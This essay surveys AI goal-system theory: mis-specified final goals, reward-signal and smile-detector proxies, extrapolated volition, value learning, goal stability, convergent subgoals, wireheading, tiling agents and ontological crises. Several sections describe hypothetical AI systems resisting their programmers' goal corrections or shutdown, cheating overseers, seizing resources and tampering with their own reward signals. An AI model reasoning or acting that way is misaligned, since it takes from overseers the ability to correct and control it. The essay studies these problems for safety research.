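A mistake in the final goal produces no such evidence. Suppose the programmers of the AI with the monitor wanted a storm warning, and chose loud noises as a stand-in for storms. If the AI finds a loudspeaker, it can make noise at any time. All its predictions come true, so it has no reason under Bayes' theorem to change anything, and the more it learns about loudspeakers, the less useful it is as a storm warning. In a cleanly causal goal system, desirability starts at the final goals, so there is nothing above them that could show they are wrong.

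The example of the AI that destroys the solar system to prove the Riemann hypothesis shows how such a mistake can happen. The disaster becomes a real danger if programmers make the proof a final goal, which Yudkowsky says would take "sheer gibbering stupidity".

A mathematician who asks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has reasons for wanting it. She may want to publish it or to understand why the hypothesis is true, and she certainly wants to be alive to read it. For her the proof is a subgoal, and it loses its value when it stops serving those reasons. Programmers who make the proof an AI's final goal copy the value she places on it but leave out the reasons that limited that value. Yudkowsky calls the missing part the "parent-goal context". Similarly, a driverless car with "reach the office" as its final goal would take a commuter there even when the office was closed.

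He thought subtler versions of this mistake were common among people who worry about controlling AI. They fear that an AI that knows the reasons for an order will use them as a loophole, so they would rather give it the order without the reasons. But withholding the reasons doesn't make the AI more likely to understand what they mean, and it removes the information that would show when a plan has defeated the order's purpose.

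This is a good argument against giving an AI orders without the reasons for them, but the programmers still have to specify a final goal. The goal "fulfil people's requests" also has reasons behind it, and so do most of those reasons. The chain ends at the things people value for their own sake, and nobody has a complete list of them.

### What happens to anything left out

Suppose an AI can use some of a town's electricity to search for the proof. If it takes *x* per cent, its chance of finding the proof this year is *x*/(*x* + 1), so 4% of the electricity gives it an 80% chance. Finding the proof has a utility of 100. Each per cent the AI takes from people's homes should subtract 4, but the programmers forgot to put this in the utility function.

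| Electricity the AI takes | Expected utility for the AI | Expected value to the town |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 4% | 80 | 64 |
| 9% | 90 | 54 |
| 49% | 98 | −98 |
| 100% | 99 | −301 |

The town does best if the AI takes 4% of the supply. The AI takes all of it, although the last half adds only about one point to its score. Heated homes don't appear in its utility function, so any gain is enough reason to cut them off.

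In *The Value Learning Problem*, Nate Soares (2015) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's general point that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The system does this when changing those variables helps it achieve its objective, and a very capable agent could find a use for almost anything.

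Getting a value slightly wrong can be much less harmful than leaving it out. If the programmers had remembered the homes but counted the loss to them as 2 instead of 4, the AI would have taken about 6% of the electricity, and the town would have got 61.6 instead of 64. But this depends on diminishing returns. If every per cent of the electricity instead produced research worth 3 and caused a true loss of 4, the town should give the AI none. An AI that counted the loss as 2 would calculate a net gain of 1 on every per cent and take all the electricity.

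If the designers add a rule limiting the AI to 4% of the electricity, it can still gain 19 points from more power, so it will turn to the fuel in the town's ambulances. Soares argues that such patches only shift the system to the nearest plan they still allow. He adds that it is unwise to build a system that constantly searches for harmful plans, even if its designers expect it to find none.

A general-purpose patch can fail too. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a machine that steers events towards futures that score highly on a user-defined function. The function gives a huge negative score to any future in which the user presses an Emergency Regret Button. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills him. This future scores very well because he never presses the button.

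Search also finds possibilities that nobody thought to rule out. Soares describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by varying and selecting them, to develop an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned the tracks on its physical circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines. The designers had not listed the tracks' ability to pick up radio signals as a relevant feature.

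### Rewarding the signs of happiness

In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed that a machine learn to recognise what is good instead of working from a definition. As Soares describes the plan, programmers first train a simple system to recognise positive emotions from people's faces, voices and body language. A more intelligent system then chooses the actions it predicts will produce the most positive emotion, as measured by the simple system.

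The objection is that the recogniser responds to signs of happiness, so the most efficient way to trigger it might be to build vast numbers of small machines that imitate happy people. The matter in one 70-kilogram person would make a million such machines weighing 70 milligrams each. Soares points out that nearly everything that has ever looked happy to us has been about the size of a person and has mattered morally. Hibbard's goal specifies neither size nor moral worth, so a system that maximises the number of things recognised as happy will sacrifice both.

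A smile indicates happiness roughly as a falling barometer indicates rain. A causal goal system whose final goal is rain won't value a low needle, because the needle doesn't cause rain. But if the programmers make the low needle itself the final goal, the system will look for the easiest way to lower it, and will correctly conclude that it can push the needle down with a finger.

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), the AI researcher Richard Loosemore recounts the argument between Hibbard and Yudkowsky over this plan. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied in 2006 that this assumed an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face. Yudkowsky later answered that even if the recogniser rejected every fake, the AI would still make as many smiling human faces as the available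 matter allowed.

Hibbard's reply conflates two parts of his design. The intelligent planner may correctly identify which faces are human, but the simple recogniser determines what counts toward the goal. Soares reports that Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes a design with three main changes. The first is a *model-based utility function*, which rates the state of the world as represented in the AI's model rather than the AI's raw observations. This is meant to prevent what Hibbard calls self-delusion. An AI that wants to see happy people could point its camera at a photograph of a cheerful crowd, but it would gain nothing because its model would represent the scene as a photograph.

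The second change is that the AI learns human values statistically, because Hibbard thinks people can't describe them adequately with rules. The third is that the utility function rates outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another. This is meant to stop the AI from changing people so that they approve of whatever it does.

Suppose people today would rate ordinary life at 60 and life on a happiness drug at 5, but would rate the drugged life at 100 once they were on the drug. An AI that uses people's ratings at the time of the outcome will drug them, while an AI that uses today's ratings will leave them alone. But people's values sometimes improve, and an AI that always used the ratings of a slave-owning society would have preserved slavery. If the AI uses newer ratings as time passes, it needs some way to tell moral progress from manipulation. Hibbard discusses how an AI might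 adapt as humanity's values evolve, and presents the whole design as work in progress.

### Would an intelligent system see what people meant?

Loosemore thinks that most of these disaster stories contradict themselves. In his main example, programmers tell a superintelligent AI to maximise human happiness, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip against their will. If a person proposed this as a way to make people happy, most of us would question their sanity, and Loosemore sees no reason to call a machine superintelligent if it has the same idea.

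Loosemore's argument starts from the AI's knowledge that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it has to cut its searches short. If the programmers tell this AI that the drip is the result of a design error, the story can continue only if the AI answers that it doesn't care. Loosemore says this assumes a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which the AI never questions a conclusion it has reached. He argues that no coherent system could accept that doctrine while knowing that its reasoning can fail, so he expects the AI to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, an online version of the essay, claims only that the AI would become "(probably) safer".

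His critics reply that the AI's behavior doesn't depend on how confident it is in its reasoning. A forum response, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, explains that on Yudkowsky's view the AI understands the protest and learns that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake. It continues because nobody programmed it to want what they meant. Soares compares this with how people respond to evolution. We know that natural selection made sex pleasurable because sex leads to reproduction, but we don't conclude that contraception is wrong.

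Suppose the AI's code defines happiness as a high dopamine level, and the AI plans to raise dopamine with a drip. The programmers would object just as strongly whether or not the drip raised dopamine, so by Bayes' theorem their protest is not evidence about whether the plan will work. Because the AI knows that it makes mistakes, it has a reason to check the pump again.

Suppose instead that the final goal is whatever the programmers meant by "happiness", and the AI is 90% confident that the drip qualifies. It expects them to protest 1% of the time if it is right and 99% of the time if it is wrong. Out of 1,000 such cases, it would be right in 900 and hear 9 protests, and wrong in 100 and hear 99. After a protest, its confidence that the drip qualifies should therefore fall to 9/108, or about 8%. This AI is no more intelligent than the other one and has heard the same words, but its final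 goal makes the protest relevant.

The dispute is largely about where the system stores its goal. The critics imagine a utility function that stays the same while the AI's knowledge grows. Loosemore thinks this is a poor way to build a mind. He prefers "swarm relaxation", in which huge numbers of simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Goals would be spread through the network in the same way as knowledge, and no single statement would decide everything. He notes that the world's roughly seven billion people are already intelligences of this kind, while nobody has built a general intelligence of the kind the critics imagine.

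A causal goal system keeps its final goals apart from its beliefs, so the critics are right about what it would do. Loosemore can reply that this is a reason not to build one. His stronger claim, that such a system would repair itself, doesn't follow, because the system would judge any redesign by its effect on the goal it already has, and a redesign that ended the drip would score badly. The human example isn't very reassuring either, since many people have understood exactly what others wanted and harmed them anyway.

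Programmers might try to avoid these problems by telling the AI to do what they mean, but they have to install that goal while the AI is still too simple to understand it. By the time it does understand, it already has a goal, and it will replace that goal only if doing so serves that goal. This argument is weaker for systems like current language models, which learn a great deal about what people mean before developers train them to act as assistants. Developers still have to make these systems act on that understanding.

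One proposal is to add code that checks the AI's plans with its programmers. According to Loosemore, Yudkowsky called this an extremely good idea but warned that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI instructed to ask first would do that *before* asking. It might if the programmers' approval is an outcome for it to bring about, because rewiring their brains causes approval and so becomes desirable too. The programmers could instead make their approval a condition that the AI must meet before it acts, so that rewiring them first would break the rule, but they would then have to define what counts as an action and as asking.

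### Learning a goal as moral reasoning

The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, agrees that nobody can write out a complex final goal in advance, but he draws a more hopeful conclusion. Even "maximise paperclips" doesn't settle whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a computer simulation. It also doesn't settle whether something is still a paperclip if it can never hold paper because the AI has turned all the paper and people into clips. An AI that counted only useful clips would be much less dangerous. The programmers can't answer all such questions beforehand, so the AI has to learn the answers.

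It is hard to see how anything could learn a final goal. An agent learns whether a subgoal is good by checking whether it serves the final goal. If the agent checks its final goal against some further standard, that standard was its real final goal. If it checks against nothing, any change it makes to the goal is arbitrary. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma".

His solution is *specificationism*, the view that some practical reasoning consists of making a vague aim more definite. The agent adjusts its beliefs and aims until they fit together, and any of them can be revised. He argues that coherence is demanding enough to guide this process but too formal to be a goal itself. When Scrooge comes to value warmth and company above money, we think his basic values have changed and he is better for it.

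The rest of the argument connects coherence to ethics through personal identity. Petersen discusses Hortense, a character who doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic, but she knows she will be horrified when the day comes and will cancel. To carry out her plan, she has to plot against her later self. A coherent planner has to cooperate with its later selves, and for software that can copy itself, there is no sharp difference between a later self and a descendant with the same goal.

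Petersen then extends this link into the past. The AI directs its successors towards its goals, just as its designers directed it towards theirs, so what the designers wanted helps determine its own goal. The designers' goals are connected with other people's, so the AI ends up looking for a coherent way to reconcile everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

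The step into the past seems to me the weakest, to put it as a reader might, because the two directions aren't alike.

An AI has a good reason to give its successors its goals, because the successors will then pursue them, but it has no matching reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. It could treat its predecessors' wishes as a fact about its origins, as people treat natural selection as a fact about theirs. Petersen also mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a Caligula bent on maximising suffering could be perfectly coherent.

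The first step is doubtful too. An English sentence can leave open whether staples are paperclips, but any paperclip detector the programmers install will give some answer for staples. The AI can maximise the detector's output without learning more about what the programmers meant. Petersen accepts that his argument fails for simple goals that programmers can specify in advance, and says that we might then be in serious trouble.

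He puts the chance that superintelligent systems would automatically be ethical at about 30%. His argument has roughly six steps, and if each were 82% likely given the ones before, the chance that all of them hold would be about 30%.

### Extrapolated volition

By 2004 Yudkowsky had a new proposal for what the final goal should be. He rejected any written list of moral principles, however wise. Suppose human values have components U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, and a list of ten commandments conveys the first ten fairly well. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, and an AI given only those ten would ignore the rest. It might sacrifice people's liberty to keep them from harm. This is the same problem as in the example of the town's electricity, but with hundreds of missing variables.

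Replacing the list with a single moral theory doesn't obviously help. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine a genie that will enforce any theory exactly, throughout the universe and forever. It might maximise pleasure by filling the universe with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience, minimise suffering by painlessly killing everyone, or satisfy people's desires by rewiring them to want nothing except to lie on the ground. These examples rely on intuition and don't prove that every theory would fail, but they show how much these three leave out.

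Yudkowsky starts instead from the difference between what people choose and what they want. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he said without helping him. Yudkowsky would say that Fred's *decision* is for box A but his *volition* is for box B.

*Coherent extrapolated volition* applies this idea to humanity. Our extrapolated volition is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", had grown up further together and were more like the people we would like to be. The AI acts on these wishes where they agree. The extrapolation can overrule a desire that someone would reject on reflection. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would later be horrified at himself, his extrapolated volition doesn't include the murder.

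Extrapolations can go wrong, so Yudkowsky suggests being much more careful about acting on them than about using them to prevent something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it may be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it. When people's wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory, a young AI should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

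Yudkowsky calls the extrapolation an "initial dynamic", meant to work out what people would want in its place. If they would want no such system at all, it should replace itself or shut down. The programmers therefore don't have to get everything right the first time, but their first version has to be good enough to work out correctly what people would want.

If a causal goal system aimed at what people would want on reflection, many of its errors about values would be errors of prediction, which evidence about people can correct. The system would also have a reason to look for that evidence, whereas an AI with a written list of goals has no reason to investigate whether the list is right.

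But somebody still has to define the extrapolation, and a mistake in that definition is a mistake in the final goal. Yudkowsky admits that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different results, and that some of the problems might be impossible or ill-defined. The AI would also get little feedback. Fred can open the box to see whether it contains a diamond, but nobody can check what humanity would want after centuries of reflection.

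### Learning values from data

Soares makes the more general case for learning by comparing it to recognizing cats. Nobody can write a precise rule for recognizing a cat in a video, but programmers can train a system to do it. Similarly, an AI might learn what to value from labelled examples of good and bad outcomes, and this training would adjust how it rates the outcomes it predicts.

Learning utilities from examples fits a causal goal system well, because planning stays the same and only the source of the utilities changes. The main difficulty is that the system can learn the wrong lesson from the examples. Soares retells a well-known parable about a program trained to detect tanks hidden among trees. It did very well on the original pictures, including those held back for testing, but badly on new ones. The program had learned to recognise the weather, because the pictures without tanks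 were taken on a sunny day and those with tanks on a cloudy one.

Suppose an AI considers two hypotheses equally likely: that happiness is valuable and that smiling is valuable. Its trainers show it 1,000 labelled scenes in which every happy person smiles and nobody else does. Both hypotheses predict the labels equally well, so the AI should still consider them equally likely. If the labels are right 99% of the time, one more scene, showing a smiling robot labelled worthless, would raise the AI's confidence that happiness is valuable from 50% to 99%.

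The trainers may never think to include the robot, because it seems too obvious to mention. An AI that kept both hypotheses could notice that filling the world with smiling robots would be wonderful under one and worthless under the other, and ask the trainers which is right. But there are endless differences it could ask about. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and doesn't ask whether brains matter until long after the programmers have lost interest.

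An AI with a good model of people could probably guess that they care more about brains than about the breeze. Soares therefore considers a system that identifies its operators within its world model, works out their preferences and rates outcomes accordingly. But the system needs a rule for inferring what people want from what they do, and a rule that assumed people want whatever they choose would give Fred the empty box. Designers would also need a way to keep the AI from removing its own learning process, and a way to preserve the meaning of its examples when its picture of the world changes.

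Some designers want to avoid needing a complete account of human values. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* recommends aiming for AI that follows instructions safely, mostly without long-term goals of its own. On this view, the most important motivations are those that lead the AI to reject harmful unauthorised actions, and designers can tolerate more error in these than in a goal that the AI will pursue without limit. An AI that won't take the town's electricity without permission needs a sound idea of what counts as permission, but it doesn't need to know exactly what a warm house is worth. If it refuses whatever the consequences, it is no longer a cleanly causal goal system, because the value it places on refusing doesn't come from its final goals and predictions.

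## Will the agent's final goals stay the same?

Programmers who find that they gave an AI the wrong final goal will want to change that goal, and a causal goal system has a reason to stop them. Yudkowsky showed why in 2001 with a small calculation about an AI that has three final goals, G1, G2 and G3, and is certain that all three are right. Its programmers want to delete G3. The AI predicts that if they do, it will later work only for G1 and G2, and only those two goals will be fulfilled. If it stops them, it predicts that all three will be fulfilled. It stops them because it judges both outcomes by its current goals.

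Keeping G3 in place is an ordinary subgoal that gets its value from G3, so the AI needs no pride or instinct for self-defence to pursue it, and will give it up if pursuing it would do its goals more harm than good. Yudkowsky mentions programmers who threaten to destroy an AI unless it changes its goals. Suppose each goal is worth 1, and resisting carries a probability *q* of destruction, which would leave all three goals unfulfilled. Accepting the change is worth 2 and resisting is worth 3 × (1 − *q*), so the AI should give in if *q* is above one third. Yudkowsky adds that the AI would do even better to cheat if it thought it could get away with it.

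The agent doesn't protect its subgoals in this way. The commuter who loses her keys doesn't defend her plan to drive, because the plan was only a belief about how to get paid. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom likewise limits the argument to final goals and expects an intelligent agent to revise its subgoals routinely.

Designers want this stability in an AI whose goals are good. If an AI that wants to help people considers adding a goal that would harm them, it predicts the harm and leaves the goal out. If the AI lacked this tendency, programmers could rely on its goals only until it first rewrote itself.

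But the same calculation protects a bad goal. The AI that took all of the town's electricity scored 99 by its own utility function, while the town lost 301. If the programmers now add the missing cost to people's homes, the AI will take only 4% of the supply, and by its present goal that future is worth 80. The correction would gain the town 365 points and lose the AI 19. The town's 365 points don't appear in the AI's utility function, so it resists in order to keep its 19. (Yudkowsky's remedy was to make the AI uncertain about its final goals.)

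### Subgoals that almost any final goal produces

Resisting the deletion would have made sense whatever G3 was. Yudkowsky calls a subgoal *convergent* if many different final goals lead to it. His main example is becoming more effective, which he treats as a special case of ensuring that the future contains a capable entity with goals like the agent's own. A stranger from another star with the same goals would do just as well, but the agent's own survival is the easiest way to make sure that such an entity exists.

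The best-known version of this idea is in Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteract these tendencies. He also expects them to clarify their goals. *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) gives the example of a chess-playing system whose makers also want it to play checkers. The system has to decide how much each game matters, which a utility function records.

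Bostrom agrees with the idea but dislikes the word "drive", which suggests an urge. Most people have good reasons to fill out their tax returns, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

He also argues that an agent with modest goals can want a lot of resources. An agent that cares only about its home planet could still use resources from elsewhere to build defences, or computers to plan better uses for what is on the planet. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips might never stop, because it can always check again that it has made them properly.

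Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it has succeeded, and each inspection corrects nine tenths of the remaining errors. The first inspection raises its chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. The gain never reaches zero, so the agent will keep inspecting if it gives up nothing else it values by doing so. If each inspection meant giving up something it valued as much as 0.05 percentage points, it would stop after two. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on the agent not having to give up anything else it values.

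Yudkowsky had noticed an exception that seems to cover this case. If an agent achieves a goal that no later event can undo, its survival no longer has any value to it, and every action has a desirability of zero. He guessed that the agent would go quiet, get stuck on a leftover subgoal, or act at random in something like an epileptic fit. But the paperclip example shows that the exception is narrow, because a Bayesian agent is hardly ever certain that it has finished.

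Other exceptions depend on the content of the goal. An agent whose final goal is to end its own existence won't try to survive for long. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions goals of using as few resources as possible or being as unintelligent as possible, either of which would limit an agent's growth.

Some agents also have reasons to change their final goals. Omohundro allows for this, and Bostrom gives several cases. If others can inspect an agent's goals, it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that they will make deals with it. It might also delete part of its utility function to save space. Suppose storing that part uses resources worth 1 unit, and there is a one in a thousand chance that it will ever affect a decision, with 100 units at stake. The expected value of keeping it is only 0.1 units, so the agent should delete it.

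These arguments are meant to show that convergent subgoals are common, but they don't establish how common. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a precise version of the claim in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They considered an agent in a world with finitely many states. The agent always knows which state it is in, gets its reward from the states it visits, and follows the best possible policy. If one choice leaves open every outcome that another does, apart from a relabelling of states, and also leaves open others, it is optimal for at least half of the ways of distributing a given set of rewards among the states.

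For example, suppose an agent cares only about where it ends up. If someone switches it off, it ends in one state, but if it stays on, it can choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four states. Being switched off gets the highest value in 6 of them, so staying on is best in the other 18, or 75%. With 99 states to choose from instead of three, staying on would be best in 99% of cases.

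The theorem shows that an agent doesn't need a special goal of survival to avoid shutdown, because in worlds of this kind most goals are better achieved by avoiding it. This doesn't mean that 75% of the AI systems people build will resist being switched off. Designers don't pick goals by shuffling rewards, and competent ones could choose one of the 6. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a system that only approximates the best policy.

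Yudkowsky did not consider convergent subgoals a fatal problem. An AI pursues them only as means to its final goal, so one that cares about people won't turn people into computing hardware just because most other goals would favour doing so. But pursuing convergent subgoals can still harm anything that the final goal leaves out, as happened with the town's heating.

### Valuing the signal of success

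Around 1980 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that invented rules of thumb and gave each one a numerical worth. One of the first rules it invented soon reached 999, nearly the highest worth possible. Lenat's team found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. They eventually moved part of the program into code that the rules could not modify.

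Researchers call this kind of failure *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through a wire. Some people think every intelligent agent will end up wireheading, because whatever registers success must be the agent's real goal. Yudkowsky replies that, by the same reasoning, an agent that confused its goal with a counter that recorded success should next confuse the counter with its beliefs about the counter, and so on without end.

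That reply shows only that the confusion isn't inevitable. His better argument is that an AI judges imagined futures by the goals it has now. If it imagined a future in which its goal system had broken down and registered enormous success, its reaction, he writes, would be "Uh oh" and not "Oh boy!"

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) states this argument mathematically. One of its examples is an AI that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets the AI type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum.

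Suppose the AI has ten games left and wins 60% of them if it tries. After the rewrite every move is equally good by its new utility function, so it plays carelessly and wins only 5%. Whether it types the command depends on how it evaluates the future:

| How the agent evaluates the future | Keeping its goal | Rewriting its goal |
|---|---|---|
| By the goal it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| By its present goal, assuming that it will play as before | 6 | 6 |
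| By its present goal, predicting how it will really play | 6 | 0.5 |

Everitt and colleagues call the three agents hedonistic, ignorant and realistic. The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal. The ignorant agent sees no difference between rewriting its goal and keeping it, so it may rewrite it by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to leave its goal alone. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function.

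The model exaggerates the agent's powers by letting it modify itself in any way at any time. This strengthens the result, because a realistic agent declines the harmful modifications even though it could make any of them. It does so without a penalty for changing itself, and it can still accept a change that makes its code faster and leaves its behaviour essentially the same.

Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only when this strictly increases its expected value. That rule would make the ignorant agent keep its goal when the options tie, but any small reward for typing the command would lead it to change the goal. Everitt and colleagues also point out that Hibbard proved only that *some* optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. They prove that essentially *every* optimal policy of a realistic agent leaves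 it unmodified, which is what a designer worried about safety needs to know.

Yudkowsky's causal goal system is realistic in this sense if its designers calculate values correctly. After a rewrite, the modified agent may choose by a different standard, so the "max" in Bellman's equation no longer holds. The designers have to replace the "max" for later steps with a prediction of what the modified agent will do.

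An agent can be realistic and still value the wrong thing. If the chess player's goal is to receive a high reward, it will keep that goal and may try to control the rewards instead of winning games. Everitt and colleagues note that a utility function, unlike a plain reward signal, can take the agent's own actions into account, which can prevent this.

### Trusting a successor

A realistic agent has to predict what its modified self will do. This is hard when the modified self is more intelligent, since an agent that could work out all its successor's decisions in advance wouldn't need the successor. The agent therefore has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found that a simple kind of agent can't do this even when its successor reasons exactly as it does.

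The agent has a set of axioms, T, and acts only after proving from T that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that uses the same axioms and rule.

1. The agent knows that its successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that those actions really will be safe. It therefore needs the principle "if T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe".
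3. The agent can use only T to prove this principle, so T would have to vouch for its own proofs.
4. *Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, says that T can prove "if T proves X, then X" only when T already proves X.
5. The agent hasn't yet proved that its successor's future actions are safe, because it doesn't know what they will be. It can't prove the principle for them, and so it refuses to build the successor.

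To see why T can't prove that everything it proves is true, let X be "1 = 2". The statement "if T proves that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2" means that T never proves that 1 = 2, and so that T is free of contradiction. Kurt Gödel had already shown that no consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

The agent can still trust a successor that uses weaker axioms, if T is strong enough to prove them reliable. That successor can in turn trust only one with still weaker axioms, so each generation can prove less than the last, which is the opposite of what self-improvement is supposed to achieve. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this obstacle in some cases but considered them a partial answer. They left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should approve its successors.

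*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) later showed that proof-based agents can also approve similar successors in an environment that takes the form of a causal graph with a particular structure. This is close to the setting of a causal goal system, but the agent still has to prove that its environment has the required properties.

Critics doubt that this matters in practice. They argue that programmers routinely prove useful facts about software even though no method works for every program, and that an AI could presumably do the same for its successors. They add that most agents act on good evidence without waiting for proof. But small risks add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of preserving the goal, and nothing repairs the errors, the original goal has only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites. If the risk per rewrite were one in a million,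 that chance would be 99.9%. It is hard to establish a risk that low through ordinary testing, so some use of proof seems reasonable, but it doesn't follow that the agent has to prove its own axioms sound.

Existing self-improving systems rely on tests. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, studies coding agents that edit their own code. Earlier systems kept the versions that scored best on programming benchmarks and developed those further. Wang and colleagues found that a version's benchmark score doesn't reliably indicate how well it can improve itself further. The score is presumably an even weaker guide to whether a version has kept its predecessor's goals, since programming benchmarks aren't designed to measure that.

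### When the world model changes

An agent can also lose its goal even if nobody changes it. Suppose an AI's goal is to keep a house full of caloric, the invisible fluid that many eighteenth-century chemists believed heat to be. Its world model has two states, and its utility function assigns 100 to a house full of caloric and 0 to a house without any. The AI then learns modern physics. Its new model contains molecules moving at various speeds but no caloric, so its utility function no longer refers to anything in the model.

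Peter de Blanc called this an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's *ontology* is the set of things that exist according to its model. The agent's motivation to preserve its goals doesn't help here, because it would judge each possible translation by its present goal, and that goal gives no value to any of the new states.

De Blanc proposed translating by behaviour. The agent looks for a way to match the states of the two models so that they respond as similarly as possible to the same actions and produce similar observations. A match can be partial. The value of a new state *s* is then the average value of the old states *o* that it corresponds to:

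U_new(*s*) = Σ P(*o* | *s*) × U_old(*o*)

In the old model, lighting the stove fills the house with caloric and opening the windows lets it out. In the new model, lighting the stove speeds the molecules up and opening the windows slows them down. Fast molecules therefore match a house full of caloric and get a value of 100, while slow ones match an empty house and get 0. A middling speed that behaves 60% like a full house and 40% like an empty one gets 60. The AI keeps heating the house, which is surely what its makers wanted.

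The method is less reassuring when a goal depends on something that behaviour doesn't reveal. An AI that values people may come to describe them as arrangements of atoms. If it builds a puppet that responds to every test as a person would, the puppet will match "person" and be given a person's value, whether or not it feels anything. The original goal may have been just as vague about this, but the vagueness made no difference before such puppets existed.

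Bostrom mentions de Blanc's problem only in a footnote, where he treats the translation as a change in how the agent represents its goal. This fits the caloric example well, but in the puppet example, translating the goal requires deciding what the original goal was.

### An overseer that never changes

Goertzel once doubted that anyone could predict the stability of a goal system from first principles. In his 2002 exchange with Yudkowsky, he suspected that the real study of the subject would have to wait for AI systems about as intelligent as a chimpanzee. By 2010 he thought that theorists could probably prove something useful, as long as some parts of the AI stayed fixed.

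In *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010) he calls an AI *steadfast* if it keeps pursuing the same goals over a long time. A Chinese friend had told him that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and keep reminding it of its goals. In his design, the parent's role is filled by a Goal Evaluator, which is separate from the AI and rates every possible future by how well that future fulfils the goal. The AI looks for better programs to run itself, a Predictor estimates what each would lead to, and a fixed Metaprogram installs the one with the best prospects. The AI can also replace its Predictor, once a fixed Tester has checked the new one against past events. One of the AI's goals is to preserve this whole arrangement.

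Goertzel conjectured that the AI would provably keep the arrangement if the Evaluator worked as intended and nobody interfered with the hardware. He had worked out part of a proof but did not give one. The design resembles Lenat's protected code, and it probably avoids much of the Löbian obstacle, because the part that approves new programs never has to approve a replacement for itself.

Yudkowsky thought that sealing off the goal system would work for a young AI but not in the long run. He would also stop a young AI from modifying its goals, but by having it believe that such changes are probably disastrous. The AI could refine this belief once it could predict the effects of those changes. Goertzel's assumption about the hardware leaves out Yudkowsky's worry that an AI could become capable enough to reach the parts it isn't supposed to touch.

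When a reader asked whether the AI might wirehead itself, Goertzel answered that it could do so only by modifying the fixed arrangement or the Evaluator. But the AI could also search for futures the Evaluator rates too highly, as Hibbard's planner might with its happy-face recogniser. Goertzel thought the Evaluator was the hard part. It has to adjust the goal as the world changes while keeping to the goal's original spirit. An Evaluator that improved itself by the same method would also need an Evaluator of its own, a "Chinese Grandparent".

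A proof also would not guarantee good results. In a comment on *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI* (2010), Yudkowsky says he hopes to prove only facts about the AI's thinking, such as that it will try to maximise a certain goal given its beliefs and will keep doing so as it modifies itself. Goertzel replies in the post that such an AI could still bring disaster, and imagines aliens who destroy any planet that produces a being with an IQ above 1,000. The aliens are far-fetched, but ordinary false beliefs could also lead a well-intentioned AI to cause harm. Goertzel instead proposes an AI that also tries to keep itself simple enough for others to estimate how well it will do. He thought researchers could begin to test this idea with existing methods.

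### Minds without a separate goal part

All these arguments assume that an agent has one part that holds its goals and another that reasons about how to achieve them. Critics reply that human minds don't divide in this way. People often act against what they sincerely say they want, and it is hard to tell whether their goals changed or their self-control failed. If an AI's goals are spread through the same network as its knowledge, as Loosemore recommends, then everything it learns may shift its goals a little. An AI that learns how easily children get hurt might come to care more about protecting them, and there would be no stored copy of the old goal to compare with the new one.

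Such an agent could still resist a large and obvious change. But it couldn't do the 2001 calculation exactly, because it has no list of goals in which to count two out of three.

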